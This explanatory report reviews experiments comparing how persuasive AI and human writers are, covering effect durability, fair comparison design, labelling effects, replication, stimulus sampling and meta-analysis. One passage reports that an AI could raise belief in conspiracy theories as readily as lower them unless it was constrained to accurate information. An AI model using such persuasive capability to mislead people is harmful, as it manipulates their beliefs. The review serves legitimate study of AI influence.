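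Participants rated Claude above the canvassers on all seven persuasion techniques the researchers asked about, although its instructions mentioned only one. Claude may have used the others without being asked. People who had enjoyed the conversation, or had just donated, may also have rated everything about it more highly.

It is unclear whether throughput also explains the donations. This experiment did not include a slowed version of Claude, and in the petition experiments, conversations full of information were less effective at getting people to act.

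### How long the effects last

In the "levers" experiments, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's immediate effect remained after one month. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues invited everyone from the four experiments to a follow-up survey, typically 10 months after the conversation for the first two experiments and about 5 months after it for the other two.

| Persuader | Immediate effect on attitudes | After 5 to 10 months |
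|---|---|---|
| AI | 12.9 points | 1.9 points |
| Humans | 7.3 points | 0.4 points |

In a follow-up survey months later, about 15% of AI's effect remained, compared with about 5% of the humans' effect. The gap between them had shrunk from 5.6 points to 1.5. The two percentages are unstable because the remaining effects are so small, so they are not good evidence that AI's influence fades more slowly. The follow-up was also not part of the original plan, and the people who answered it may differ from those who didn't.

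Participants in the fourth experiment received another £1 and could again give some of it to Save the Children, but the researchers could no longer detect any effect of the earlier conversation on donations.

A single conversation with an AI therefore seems to shift attitudes substantially for a short time and only slightly in the long run. The short-term shift could still matter for a decision made the same day, such as a donation or a purchase. These experiments do not show whether repeated conversations would sustain or increase the effect.

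### Does writing more count as being more persuasive?

AI had an advantage over coached debaters, but it disappeared when the AI had to write like them. Whether that advantage made AI "more persuasive" depends on how the term is defined.

The case for saying yes is that persuasiveness is judged by results. People who talked to the unrestricted AI changed their minds more, and the speed that helped it is part of the system. A calculator is better than a person at arithmetic even though the two would tie if the calculator had to work at human speed. An AI used in a real chat would not wait 92 seconds before replying. Participants also had to read what the AI wrote, and could leave after the second turn. They rated its arguments as stronger, not just more numerous.

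One argument against calling AI more persuasive is that the phrase usually implies more skill. If one lawyer could speak for an hour and the other for ten minutes, a win for the first would be weak evidence that they were the better advocate. On similar terms, AI was about as persuasive as a coached debater. This fits the approximate parity in single messages, where both sides wrote similar amounts and had time to think. The experiment's rules also widened the difference in speed. The platform blocked copying and pasting to keep out AI-generated text, and human persuaders could not type while waiting for a reply. Campaign staff with a library of prepared answers could send 300 words as quickly as an AI does, but none of these experiments tested that.

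The tie also does not show whether the AI is as skilled as the debaters. The slowed AI was still instructed to lead with information, a strategy chosen because it worked in conversations with no tight word limit. With 51 words per reply, a story or a well-chosen question might have worked better. The debaters, by contrast, had hours to adapt to the format.

The unrestricted result is the relevant one for predicting what happens when someone argues with an AI by text, provided that people keep reading, which they may not do outside a paid survey. The slowed result is more relevant to the fear that AI can influence people in ways humans cannot match or understand. There is little sign of that in these experiments. The AI did what a well-informed person with unlimited typing speed might do, so its advantage should be smaller where people can prepare their text in advance.

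## What makes a comparison fair: authors, selection and labels

AI lost its lead over coached debaters when it had to write as briefly and slowly as they did, so its lead depended partly on the conditions. Any gap between AI and human text likewise depends on how skilled and motivated the human authors are, how the texts are selected, whether one side's texts are longer, and who participants think wrote them. The gap an experiment reports therefore combines these effects with any difference in writing ability.

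### How a 4-point lead can disappear

Suppose researchers test messages in favour of a new tram line. A model writes 20 messages of about 250 words each, and a panel of readers picks the best five for the experiment. The researchers also pay 20 people a small fee to write one message each. These average 150 words, and the researchers use all of them. Compared with a control group, support for the tram line rises by 9 points among readers of the AI messages and by 5 among readers of the human ones.

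The researchers then repeat the experiment with all 20 AI messages, and the AI's effect falls to 7 points. Finally, they ask the model for 20 new messages of 150 words, use all of them, and get an effect of 5 points.

| AI messages | AI's effect | Human effect | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best 5 of 20, 250 words | 9 | 5 | 4 |
| All 20, 250 words | 7 | 5 | 2 |
| All 20, 150 words | 5 | 5 | 0 |

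In this example, selection and length each account for 2 points. Real results may not separate this cleanly. If extra words help only the good messages, for example, the number of points attributed to each factor depends on which difference the researchers remove first.

They could also have matched the two sides by helping the humans, asking them for 250 words and having the panel pick their best five messages. The humans might then have come out ahead, because picking the best messages helps more when the messages vary more, and messages from 20 people probably vary more than 20 answers from one model to the same prompt.

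Length is also hard to match. In the throughput test, Hackenburg and colleagues matched average message length, but conversations with the slowed AI averaged 6.4 turns and those with coached debaters averaged 4.7. Multiplying turns by words per message gives roughly 350 words for the AI and 280 for the debaters, so the AI still wrote about a quarter more per conversation.

### Which people the AI is compared with

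Different human baselines suit different questions.

| Human baseline | Example | Question it can answer |
|---|---|---|
| Posts found online | The tweets collected by Spitale and colleagues | Would readers respond differently if AI text replaced what they see now? |
| Crowd workers | The lay writers in the smoking-ban study | Is AI more persuasive than an ordinary person who is paid to try? |
| Political consultants | The messages on elections, deportations and vaccines | Could a campaign use AI instead of its usual writers? |
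| Elite debaters | The live conversations run by Hackenburg and colleagues | Is AI more persuasive than people selected for their skill in argument? |

All four questions are reasonable, but answering one does not answer the others. For example, if AI outperforms random Twitter users, that does not show it writes better than professionals.

AI's measured lead over humans can depend a lot on which humans it is compared with. In the first of the 2026 experiments, where all sides argued for the same policy positions, AI led random laypeople by 8.2 points and elite debaters by 4.6.

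The debaters also had time to prepare and much larger prizes to win, so the 3.6-point difference between those two groups mixes skill with preparation and motivation. Pay alone doesn't seem to explain much, since the canvassers earned the most per hour and did no better than the tournament winners.

The human persuaders may also have picked the wrong approach. In 71% of their conversations, they reported relying more on stories, the other person's values, or questions and listening than on facts. AI's lead over these conversations was 6.0 points, and they were no more persuasive than the fact-led human ones. But the persuaders chose their own approach, so this comparison cannot show whether they would have done better with a different one.

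Giving both sides the same instructions also makes a comparison fairer. *Leading and Misleading* (Hayes and Meader, 2026) gave AI and human authors the same prompt to persuade people to do sensible or foolish things. AI did better on every measure, though by less for attitudes and behaviour. But identical instructions do not guarantee equal effort, especially from people with little to gain. AI also does not always beat ordinary people. In *Can (A)I Change Your Mind?* (Havin, Kleinman and colleagues, 2025), 200 participants adopted AI and human views about equally, both from written paragraphs and in live chat, although a study of that size could easily miss a lead of a few points.

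Since the release of ChatGPT, some "human" text may not be human at all. Paid writers can ask a chatbot for help, and posts collected online now include many by AI. If a share q of the supposedly human texts comes from AI, and those texts work as well as the other AI texts, then

observed gap = (1 − q) × true gap

If AI text were truly 4 points more persuasive than human text, but AI had written a quarter of the supposedly human texts, the experiment would find a lead of 3 points. Hackenburg and colleagues blocked copying and pasting to prevent writers from submitting AI text.

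Some important human comparison groups still haven't been tested. Hackenburg and colleagues mention experienced salespeople, negotiators and politicians, who might be more persuasive than the people they tested. Their persuaders were also all strangers to the people they talked to, whereas a friend or a family doctor starts with trust.

### Who picks the texts

Researchers often discard AI outputs that failed to follow the instruction, as Spitale and colleagues did with tweets and Goldstein and colleagues did in one analysis of GPT-3's articles. They usually argue that a real user would discard these too. Doing so is sensible when measuring how persuasive AI is with a human editor, but it overstates how persuasive the model is without one, because failures are part of its performance. Live conversations mostly avoid this problem, since nobody removes a bad reply before the other person sees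 it.

A stronger form of selection is to have people choose the best outputs, as Kreps and colleagues did with GPT-2's stories. Human editing can also help the AI. For example, Gallegos and colleagues corrected factual errors in their GPT-4o messages by hand. This doesn't bias a label experiment, where every group reads the same text, but in a comparison of AI and human writing, the AI text would benefit from human fact-checking.

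Selection also affects the human texts, and it can favor either side of the comparison. A newspaper article has usually gone through an editor, and the human messages in the 24-model experiment had already proved persuasive in earlier research. But crowd workers often write one quick draft for a small payment, and the researchers use these drafts without screening them.

Selecting people or texts by their results partly selects for luck, because some winners will have had an easy audience. The persuasion tournament avoided this problem by having its winners persuade new people in the main experiment. Luck in the tournament therefore can't have inflated their lead over random laypeople, although better pay and more practice may have.

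Whether both sides should have the same number of drafts depends on the purpose of the comparison. A model can produce 20 drafts for pennies, while a person might need a week. Comparing the best of 20 AI messages with a consultant's only draft could be realistic for a campaign with a fixed budget, but it is an unfair test of writing ability. Researchers can serve both purposes by reporting averages for all the AI texts and for the selected ones.

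### Labels on policy messages and headlines

Readers may react differently to the same text depending on who they think wrote it. For their label experiment, Gallegos and colleagues took four of the 56 claims in Anthropic's set, on geoengineering, drug imports, pay for college athletes and the liability of social media platforms. Few people have firm views on these topics, so the messages, and therefore the labels, had a good chance of affecting readers' opinions.

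Support for the policies rose by an average of 9.74 points among the 1,601 participants. It rose 1.04 points less with the AI label than with the human one (95% confidence interval −2.89 to 0.80), and 0.11 points more than with no label (−1.73 to 1.96). The labels also had no significant effect on how accurate people found the message or whether they would share it. These intervals rule out a large loss of persuasiveness from the AI label, but not a loss of 1 or 2 points.

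Some participants did not believe the labels. Excluding them increased the AI label's disadvantage against the human label to 1.82 points, just short of statistical significance (P = 0.063). This analysis is less trustworthy than the main one because belief in the label was not randomly assigned. Someone who finds a message weak may be quicker to doubt that a policy expert wrote it, and excluding such people makes the human label look more effective. Older participants also responded less well to the AI label than to the human one, by about 3 points, but the researchers checked five characteristics, which makes a chance finding more likely.

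Altay and Gilardi found that labeling headlines as AI-generated had a small negative effect. In their first experiment, the label lowered the perceived accuracy of AI-written headlines by 0.21 points on a six-point scale. The drop was about as large for human-written headlines wrongly labeled as AI-generated, and it was similar for true and false headlines. Labeling a headline as false had roughly three times the effect of an AI label.

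According to the abstract, AI labels also made people less willing to share headlines. For AI-written headlines, this conclusion comes from analyses that combine accuracy and sharing. The drop in sharing alone was not significant in either experiment (P = 0.27 and P = 0.085).

The second experiment, with about 3,000 people in the US and UK, tested what readers take "AI-generated" to mean. Some participants were told that AI had only improved the style of a journalist's article, others that it had written a first draft from a journalist's sources, and others that it had chosen the topic and written everything. In the last group, the label lowered ratings about as much as it did without an explanation. In the other two groups, it had no significant effect. Readers seem to rate articles with an unexplained AI label lower because they assume no journalist was involved.

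Earlier label experiments also had mixed results. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024) describes one by Teigen and colleagues in which people judged identical arguments less persuasive when they were labeled as AI-written. In another, by Böhm and colleagues, disclosing AI authorship made the author seem less competent but did not change people's intention to use or share the advice. People can rate an argument as unpersuasive and still be persuaded by it.

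An AI label can help when a message contradicts the reader's own opinion, a situation Lu, Tormala and Duhachek (2025) studied in *Receptive to AI*. *How AI Sources Can Increase Openness to Opposing Views*, from the same line of research, reports four experiments with 2,061 people. Participants were more receptive to an opposing message when they thought it came from an AI, which they saw as less biased, more informative and less intent on persuading them.

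### Arguing with a supposed AI

The conversation experiments in *From people to prompts* (Tomaino and Jung, 2026, *Journal of Personality and Social Psychology*) also favoured the AI label. The language model always argued against the participant's initial opinion, and only its stated identity varied.

Those who thought they were talking to an AI were persuaded more and argued less. They disagreed openly less often, used fewer words such as "but" and "however", and gave fewer reasons for their own position. Tomaino and Jung's explanation has three steps:

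1. People think an AI can't change its mind. In pilot studies, many described its opinions as fixed or hard-coded.
2. Part of the appeal of arguing is the chance to win the other side over, so there seems little point in arguing with an AI.
3. Arguing makes people come up with reasons for what they already think, which strengthens their opinion. People who don't argue are easier to persuade.

The researchers tested this explanation by changing the supposed causes. When they told participants that the AI could be persuaded, participants argued more, and Tomaino reports that the AI's advantage shrank. The same happened when participants had the goal of persuading their partner. The AI label no longer gave an advantage when nobody could reply to the message. These experiments are better evidence than a correlation between arguing less and being persuaded more, which could arise because people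 who find an argument convincing have less to say against it.

The effect doesn't appear in every conversation. PsyPost's *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies* reports on an experiment in which a chatbot reduced conspiracy beliefs whether or not people recognised it as an AI. *Chatbots Reduce Health-Related Conspiracy Beliefs*, a 2026 experiment with 554 people, suggests the opposite of what Tomaino and Jung found. According to its full title, the chatbot worked "Not Because of but Despite Being Perceived as AI".

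### How the label results fit together

In the policy experiment, Gallegos and colleagues found no effect of labels on attitudes, accuracy ratings or answers about sharing. These results count against the explanation that labels affect ratings of a text but not attitudes, although Altay and Gilardi's headline results fit it.

Part of the disagreement may just be statistical. Altay and Gilardi found a penalty of 2 to 4 points on a 0-to-100 scale. Gallegos and colleagues planned their experiment to detect a difference of 3 points, so they could have missed a penalty of that size or smaller.

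The texts also gave readers different amounts of information. Altay and Gilardi's participants saw a headline with a picture and no news outlet, so the label was one of the few clues to whether the story was true. The policy messages contained evidence and expert endorsements that readers could judge. The labels were also worded differently, and "an expert AI model" sounds more reliable than "Generated by Artificial Intelligence".

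When a text argues against readers' opinions, they can suspect a human author of bias, and an AI label may reduce that suspicion. The policy experiment deliberately used topics on which few people had taken sides, so there was less suspicion for a label to reduce.

Tomaino and Jung's result depends on people being able to reply. They found no AI advantage for one-way messages, which agrees with the policy experiment. The conspiracy experiments are harder to reconcile with this result because they also used conversations. The topic may matter. There is no right answer about the best time of day to exercise, so arguing is easy and people do it for fun. Someone facing detailed evidence about a conspiracy theory may have few counterarguments, whatever the source of the evidence. None of these experiments tests this explanation directly.

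### Hiding or revealing the author

Stanford University (2025) describes two of these lines of research. Bai and colleagues hid the author and found that AI and human messages were about equally persuasive. Lu and colleagues told people the supposed source and found them more open to opposing views when these were attributed to an AI. The findings are compatible because only the second study tested the effect of naming a source.

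If human text carries no label and AI text does, as most labelling proposals would require, the two questions are related like this:

gap with disclosure = gap with hidden authors + effect of the AI label

In Altay and Gilardi's first experiment, participants rated ChatGPT's headlines 0.23 points more accurate than human ones without labels. The AI label lowered the ratings of ChatGPT's headlines by 0.21 points, which would leave a lead of only 0.02 points. A study that hid the author would therefore report that people believe AI headlines more, but it would report no difference if it truthfully labelled the AI headlines.

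For policy messages, the label effect is close to zero, so the two designs should give similar results. In conversations where people would otherwise argue back, Tomaino and Jung's findings imply that telling people they are talking to an AI could make it more persuasive.

Studies of covert propaganda should hide authorship from participants, because propagandists don't disclose that they use AI. Studies should disclose authorship if they test a chatbot that people know is AI, or if they aim to predict the effect of a labelling law such as the European Union's AI Act.

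Readers who aren't told who wrote a text may still think an AI wrote it. In Bai and colleagues' gun-control study, run when few people had used a chatbot, 94% of those who read an AI message thought a person had written it. Of the participants who saw no label in the 2024 policy experiment, 39% thought the author was human, 31% thought it was an AI and the rest were unsure. The two studies used different models and questions, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but readers' default assumption has probably changed. A replication that hides the author could therefore get a different result today, even with the same texts.

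Beliefs about the author also make the largest AI advantage over experts harder to interpret. Hackenburg and colleagues did not tell participants whether their partner was human. They also did not ask participants to guess, because most had several conversations and the question could have affected the later ones. But a partner who answers with 300 words in under a second is easy to recognise as an AI. If participants then argued back less, as Tomaino and Jung would predict, some of the AI's lead came from their beliefs about it.

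Slowing the AI down would have weakened that belief as well as reducing the amount of text. Participants rated the slowed AI 7.5 points more human-like, so they may have argued with it more. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that speed could also discourage arguing because long, rapid messages leave people less opportunity to think of objections. To separate these explanations, researchers could tell everyone truthfully that they are talking to an AI and vary only how fast it replies and how long its messages are.

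## Replication: which results have been repeated and which have not

A repeated experiment might give a different result because readers' assumptions have changed, because the original result was due to chance, or because the original analysis contained a mistake. Researchers need a different kind of study to check for each of these.

### Three kinds of repetition

Reproduction means rerunning the analysis on the original data. For the smoking-ban study, that would mean recalculating the 0.26-point gap from Bai and colleagues' files. Reproduction catches faulty code, arithmetic errors and participants who should not be in the dataset. In the GPT-4 debates, one such error had made the benefit of personal data look statistically significant.

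A direct replication repeats the study with new participants and changes as little else as possible. Researchers would show the same 100 smoking-ban messages to another 1,200 Americans and ask them the same five questions. This would test whether the first result depended on who happened to take part.

A conceptual replication tests the same claim in a different way, perhaps with a newer model, new writers and a new topic such as speed limits. If the result holds, it probably isn't specific to one set of texts, but if it doesn't, the studies usually differ in too many ways to tell why.

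Studies of single messages are easy to replicate directly because the texts still exist. It is harder to replicate studies of conversations, because nobody can talk to a model once its developer withdraws it, and repeating the study with a newer model is not a direct replication.

The table shows what happened when researchers tested the main findings more than once.

| Finding | Further tests | Did it hold? |
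|---|---|---|
| Readers find AI news about as credible as journalists' news | Several teams, with different models and articles | Mostly |
| Readers believe false claims more when AI wrote them | Several teams | No, the results conflict |
| People are about as willing to share AI text as human text | Three teams | Yes, within about 2 points |
| A single AI message is about as persuasive as a human one | Several teams, with lay writers, propagandists and consultants | Mostly |
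| AI is more persuasive than ordinary people in conversation | Several teams | Mostly, but not for every model or task |
| AI is more persuasive than experts in conversation | The original team, in three experiments | Yes |
| AI raises more money than human persuaders | Cheung, with a different design | No |
| Personal data makes AI much more persuasive | The "levers" experiments | No, the gain was under half a point |

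Almost all of these further tests are conceptual replications. Hackenburg and colleagues came closest to a direct replication when they repeated their own comparison with experts. Their three attitude experiments used the same platform and the same 10 policy positions, and the results did not differ meaningfully between experiments. But because the same team ran all three, it could have repeated its own mistakes, and some of the models and human persuaders changed between experiments.

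Outsiders can reproduce the statistics in that research because the data and code are public, but they can't repeat the count of factual claims in the conversations because the researchers released only 24 example transcripts. The UK AI Security Institute, which funded the work, doesn't let them share the rest, partly because someone could use the transcripts to train a more persuasive AI.

### Talking people out of conspiracy theories

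The kind of replication matters for one of the best-known experiments on AI persuasion. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), people talked with GPT-4 Turbo about a conspiracy theory they believed, and the model tailored its evidence to their reasons for believing it. Belief in the theory fell by about 20%, and the effect was still present two months later.

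In June 2026, the journal *Science* published Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, a notice that alerts readers to possible problems while the journal looks into them. It reports that the analysis did not screen out participants as the paper described, and that an error in merging code added spliced rows to the public dataset. These and other inconsistencies made some of the paper's figures hard to reproduce. The researchers reanalysed their raw data and told *Science* that the new results matched the old ones in direction, statistical significance and size.

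Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories* adds some outside support. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan told the site that he and his students had "reproduced" the results in two independent experiments at Dartmouth College, which this section would call replications. Nyhan also called for journals to carry out "full replications" using authors' data and code, which this section calls reproductions. The article gives no sample sizes or effects for the Dartmouth experiments, so they are weaker evidence than a published replication.

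On 29 September 2026, Costello, Pennycook and Rand added corrected data to the paper's public archive. After consistent screening, 748 participants remain in the first experiment and 1,346 in the second. Of these 2,094, 2,044 rated their belief both before and after the conversation, and the average reduction in belief is still about 20%. A companion archive contains the code and a detailed list of the corrections, so others can now check the analysis. The researchers produced both archives themselves, and neither is a verdict from *Science*.

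Even if all the figures are now correct, the study can't show that AI is more persuasive than people, because it had no human persuader. Participants in the control group also talked to an AI, but about an unrelated topic. A well-informed person with the same evidence and patience might have done just as well.

Several conceptual replications have the same limitation:

- *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* tested 789 Americans in the days after the July 2024 attempt to assassinate Donald Trump. Uko (2026), in *Purpose-built chatbot debunks conspiracy theories*, reports that chatbots can counter such theories while they are still emerging.
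- *Just the facts* compared eight versions of the debunking conversation with 1,297 participants. The effect survived most of the changes.
- ADL, a US organisation that campaigns against antisemitism, published a test on antisemitic conspiracy theories.
- Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, had AI argue for or against a theory that participants were unsure about. Across four experiments with 3,996 people, it could raise belief as well as lower it. Telling the model to use only accurate information made it much worse at promoting conspiracies.

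Members of the original team worked on at least two of these, which makes the Dartmouth experiments more valuable. The label experiment that PsyPost reported on, *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, had 955 participants, but an AI did the persuading there too.

*Debunkbot Analysis* (Dollman, 2025) presents data from the experiment's public website as a replication. After talking to the chatbot, 61% of users were less certain of their theory, 17% were more certain and the rest had not changed. But the site had no control group, and 34% of users chose not to let researchers use their data. Some of the drop could have happened without persuasion, since someone who starts at 100% certainty can only stay there or go down. The data also came from the original team, so this is more a new analysis of their material than an independent test.

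### Claude, DeepSeek and paid persuaders

The most informative case of AI against humans is a quiz in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet competed with paid human persuaders. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) found that participants chose the persuader's answer 67.5% of the time when the persuader was Claude and 59.9% when it was a person. They designed their second experiment, with DeepSeek v3, to replicate this result.

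The Claude result was repeated only weakly with DeepSeek. Participants followed DeepSeek 62.6% of the time, compared with 59.3% for people, and the difference was not statistically significant (P = 0.073). The 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.3 to 6.7 points, so this is not good evidence that DeepSeek had no lead. For lack of time, Liu and colleagues reused the human persuaders from the Claude experiment and compared only the trivia and illusion questions. Participants were therefore not randomly assigned to DeepSeek or a person, and differences between the two samples could have hidden a real lead or created a false one.

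The decline in AI's lead during the quiz replicated more clearly. DeepSeek started about 7 points ahead of people and lost 0.8 points per question, slightly slower than Claude. In both experiments, people became less willing to follow the AI after it argued for a wrong answer and they remained at least 80% confident in the right one. The rate at which people followed Claude fell from 72.6% to 60.5%. The same experience with a human persuader made no significant difference.

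Hackenburg and colleagues replicated part of the Claude experiment in 2026. They paid random laypeople under the same scheme, with a £10 bonus for the most persuasive 10%, and AI led by 8.2 points. That lead isn't directly comparable to Claude's 7.6 points, because the newer study measured average attitude change, while the Claude experiment measured the share of quiz answers that followed the persuader. Still, AI again beat people with similar incentives, even though the models, topics and outcomes were different. Luke Hewitt and Ben Tappin worked on both studies, so the teams were not fully independent.

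### Confident words or more information?

AI's lead held up better than the first explanation for it. Liu and colleagues examined the length and emotional tone of the chats and how often they contained three types of words: hedges such as "maybe", boosters such as "deeply", and maximizers such as "completely". They used mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through some other factor. It multiplies two numbers:

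effect through maximizers = extra maximizers in Claude's text × extra compliance per maximizer

With all five features in the model, only maximizers (confident words) made a significant contribution, accounting for 1.4 points of Claude's 7.9-point lead in that analysis. The estimate for the number of words was larger, at 4.8 points, but it was too uncertain to be significant, with a margin of error from −1.4 to 10.9 points. The analysis therefore measured the contribution of confident words more precisely, but did not show that they mattered more than length.

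DeepSeek already fit this explanation poorly, because it used maximizers more often than Claude but was less persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues then found that their AI models used fewer maximizers and boosters than people did. The models also used fewer hedges, but adjusting for all three types of words did not reduce AI's lead.

Hackenburg and colleagues favour the number of factual claims as the explanation. When they put claims and words in the same model, claims had the stronger link with persuasion, so the number of claims is less likely to be just a proxy for length. The number of all claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims (R² = 0.89 against 0.75), so the extra information need not be true to help. These are also correlations, but the experiment that slowed the AI down gives better evidence that quantity matters in some form.

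Both explanations could be partly right. A confident tone might help more with a trivia question, where there may be little to say, than in a 14-minute conversation about the state pension. But confident wording is no longer a plausible general explanation of AI's lead.

### Would another 55 tweets give the same result?

Repeating a study with new participants but the same texts can't show whether the result depends on those texts. This problem of stimulus sampling arises because researchers want to know about AI and human writing in general, but test only the texts they chose.

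Readers believed the false GPT-3 tweets in the study by Spitale and colleagues 3 percentage points (0.03) more often than the false human ones, with 55 tweets of each kind. If s is the standard deviation, across tweets, of the share of readers who believed each one, the standard error of the gap is:

standard error = s × √(1/55 + 1/55)

Suppose s is 0.10, which is an assumption, not a figure from the study. For example, some false tweets might have fooled almost nobody and others 20% of readers. The standard error would then be 0.10 × 0.19 = 0.019. The gap of 0.03 is about 1.6 times the standard error, so it would not be statistically significant (P ≈ 0.12). The 95% confidence interval would run from about −0.01 to 0.07, so GPT-3's false tweets could be slightly less convincing than human ones.

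The gap would be significant if s were below about 0.08, and s could be estimated from the survey responses. The calculation might also be too pessimistic, because each topic had five tweets of each kind, and comparing tweets within topics would remove some of the variation. Spitale and colleagues report comparable results when they averaged scores by tweet, but similar averages can still have a wider margin of error.

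More participants would help only a little. Each tweet got about 35 ratings, few enough that chance alone would make tweets' scores differ. With infinitely many participants, that source of error would disappear and an observed s of 0.10 would fall to about 0.086, but the gap would still not be significant (P ≈ 0.07). Reliably detecting a true gap of this size would require about 175 tweets of each kind.

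The result for true tweets is much more robust. GPT-3's lead was 0.12, and s would have to be above 0.3 to make it non-significant. Tweets would have to vary extremely, with nearly everyone accepting some true tweets and almost no one accepting others.

Arguments vary as well. In the 24-model experiment, the standard deviation of the persuasive effect between messages was 3.42 points. If messages in other experiments vary by as much, this is the gap that the choice of texts could produce when AI and human writing are equally persuasive:

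| Texts per side | Standard error | Range of gaps in 95% of experiments |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.8 points | −5.5 to 5.5 |
| 10 | 1.5 points | −3.0 to 3.0 |
| 50 | 0.7 points | −1.3 to 1.3 |

A study with three texts per side could find a 5-point lead for AI just because of which texts it used, and a replication with the same texts would probably find the same lead. This is much less likely with the 50 messages per side that Bai and colleagues used.

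Each live conversation produces new text, so the results depend less on any particular message, though they can still depend on the choice of people and topics. Hackenburg and colleagues' statistical model allows for differences between persuaders, but they tested only 10 policy positions. AI led on all 10, so the result probably doesn't depend on one unusual topic.

### Preregistration

Some results fail to replicate because researchers analysed their data in many ways and one analysis showed an effect by chance. Preregistration limits this because researchers publish their plan before they collect data. Spitale and colleagues preregistered their study, Liu and colleagues preregistered the Claude experiment, and Hackenburg and colleagues preregistered all four of their experiments.

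In the quiz research, the AI lead was a preregistered result, while the explanation based on confident words (maximizers) came from an exploratory analysis. The P value for maximizers was 0.005, which would remain significant after correcting for the five features tested. Without a correction, testing five features at the usual 5% threshold gives up to a 23% chance of at least one false positive (1 − 0.95⁵), if the tests are independent. Liu and colleagues suggest that maximizers may instead go along with some other feature of AI text that the study did not measure.

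Preregistration did not make Spitale and colleagues' 55 tweets more representative, and it does not guarantee that the code follows the published plan. Someone has to check the code against the paper to find screening errors like the one in the conspiracy study.

### Uneven dropout

Groups that start out alike can become different if people drop out. For example, if stubborn participants dropped out of the AI group but stayed in the human-persuader group, AI would look more persuasive than it is.

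Dropout is less of a concern in the study by Spitale and colleagues. Of the 869 people who responded, 157 did not finish, but everyone saw a random mix of tweets, so the same people judged both AI and human writing. Experiments that put people in separate groups should report dropout for each group. Hopkins, Costello and colleagues do this in *Supplementary Materials for Dialogues on Democracy*, for AI conversations about election denial.

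In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, between 3.5% and 5.0% of matched participants left before giving a final answer. In the first two experiments, people who talked to a human dropped out more often than those in the AI and control groups. AI was still more persuasive under a worst-case check called Lee bounds, which removes the extra participants from the group that kept more people.

If 6% of people leave the human conversations and 4% leave the AI ones, the AI group has about 2% too many people. To get the most pessimistic estimate of AI's lead, the researchers would remove the 2% of the AI group with the highest final agreement. If final answers follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 20 points, this lowers the AI group's average by about 1 point, which would reduce a 4-point lead to about 3 points.

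### Answers to please the researchers

Participants may say they have changed their minds because they think the researchers want them to. This is a bigger problem in comparisons with a control group, because people who chat about something unrelated get no hint about which way they are expected to change their views. In comparisons between AI and human persuaders, both groups get that hint, though AI might still gain an unfair advantage if its long lists of arguments make the study's purpose more obvious.

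Hackenburg and colleagues argue that politeness can't easily explain effects that last for months. This is a reasonable argument that at least some of the effect was sincere. But most of the effect had faded by the follow-up, and we can't tell from their argument how much of the faded part was sincere.

Outcomes are better evidence when participants have money at stake. In the quiz, participants who followed bad advice to please the researchers would have reduced their own chance of a bonus. Claude was still 10 points more persuasive than human persuaders when it argued for wrong answers.

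### AI taking the survey

Participants can now ask a chatbot to answer for them, and someone could set up software to complete whole surveys for the payment. If that software ignored the texts, AI's measured lead would shrink in proportion to the software's share of the responses. The lead shrinks in the same way when some of the supposedly human texts come from AI.

Software that does read the texts could cause a worse error, because part of the measured attitude change would be a language model's reaction to an argument. Simulated respondents differ from real people in how closely what they share follows what they believe, and they may also differ in what persuades them. If they responded more strongly to AI-written arguments, they could make AI-written text appear more persuasive than human-written text even if people found it no more persuasive.

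Ordinary attention checks are a weak defence against participants using AI tools, because they catch people who aren't reading, and software can read every word. Liu and colleagues told participants that using AI tools would lead to exclusion, which relies on participants being honest or researchers detecting the AI use. Hackenburg and colleagues disabled copying and pasting and had GPT-4 screen participants for engagement. These measures make casual cheating harder but would not necessarily stop software that types its own replies.

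Spitale et al. and Bai et al. collected their data around the time ChatGPT came out, so few of their participants could have used it. Researchers repeating these studies today could use the same texts and questions, but would have to make sure that participants weren't using AI to answer.

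## Heterogeneity: why an average effect says little

Experiments on AI persuasion would disagree even if no participant cheated and no analysis contained a mistake, because they test different models, people and formats. A meta-analysis combines several studies' results into one average, which can hide these differences. If AI-written text scored 5 points higher than human-written text in half of the studies and 5 points lower in the other half, the average difference would be zero, and a reader might wrongly conclude that the two are always equally persuasive.

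In a meta-analysis published in December 2025, Hölbling and colleagues found almost no average difference in persuasiveness between AI and people (g = 0.02 in AI's favor, 95% confidence interval −0.048 to 0.093). They combined 12 estimates from seven studies with 17,422 participants. On a scale from 0 to 100 with a standard deviation of 25, the difference would be half a point. But the results of the individual studies differ far more than chance alone would explain.

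### How a random-effects meta-analysis works

The simplest way to pool studies is to assume that they all measure the same true effect and differ only by chance. A random-effects meta-analysis instead lets each study have its own true effect:

result of study i = μ + uᵢ + eᵢ

Here μ is the average true effect, uᵢ is the difference between study i's true effect and that average, and eᵢ is the error from chance in who took part. The variance of uᵢ is the between-study variance, τ², which measures heterogeneity, the variation in true effects between studies. The variance of eᵢ is the sampling variance, vᵢ, which shrinks as studies get larger. For an effect measured in standard deviations, with n participants split into two equal groups, vᵢ is about 4/n.

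The pooled result is a weighted average, in which each study gets this weight:

weight of study i = 1 / (vᵢ + τ²)

If τ² were zero, each estimate's weight would be proportional to its number of participants. The three largest estimates in this meta-analysis have 72% of the participants, so they would get 72% of the weight. When τ² is large, even a very large study gets less weight, because it gives precise information about only one model, topic and set of human persuaders. With the heterogeneity here, the three largest estimates get about 36% of the weight.

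Most meta-analyses summarise heterogeneity with I²:

I² = τ² / (τ² + s²)

s² is the sampling variance of a typical study. Hölbling and colleagues report an I² of 76%, which means that about three quarters of the variation in results reflects real differences between studies and the rest is chance.

Because I² is a proportion, it does not measure how much the true effects differ. With four times as many participants in every study, s² would be a quarter of its current value and I² would rise from 76% to about 93%, even though the true effects would differ just as much.

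The prediction interval is more useful because it has the same units as the effect. It gives the range in which the true effect of a new, similar study should fall:

prediction interval = pooled average ± t × √(τ² + SE²)

SE is the standard error of the average, and t is a multiplier that depends on the number of estimates (2.23 for 12 of them). The confidence interval leaves out τ² because it describes only how well we know the average. With enough studies, its width can shrink toward zero, but a prediction interval always stays at least as wide as the real spread of effects.

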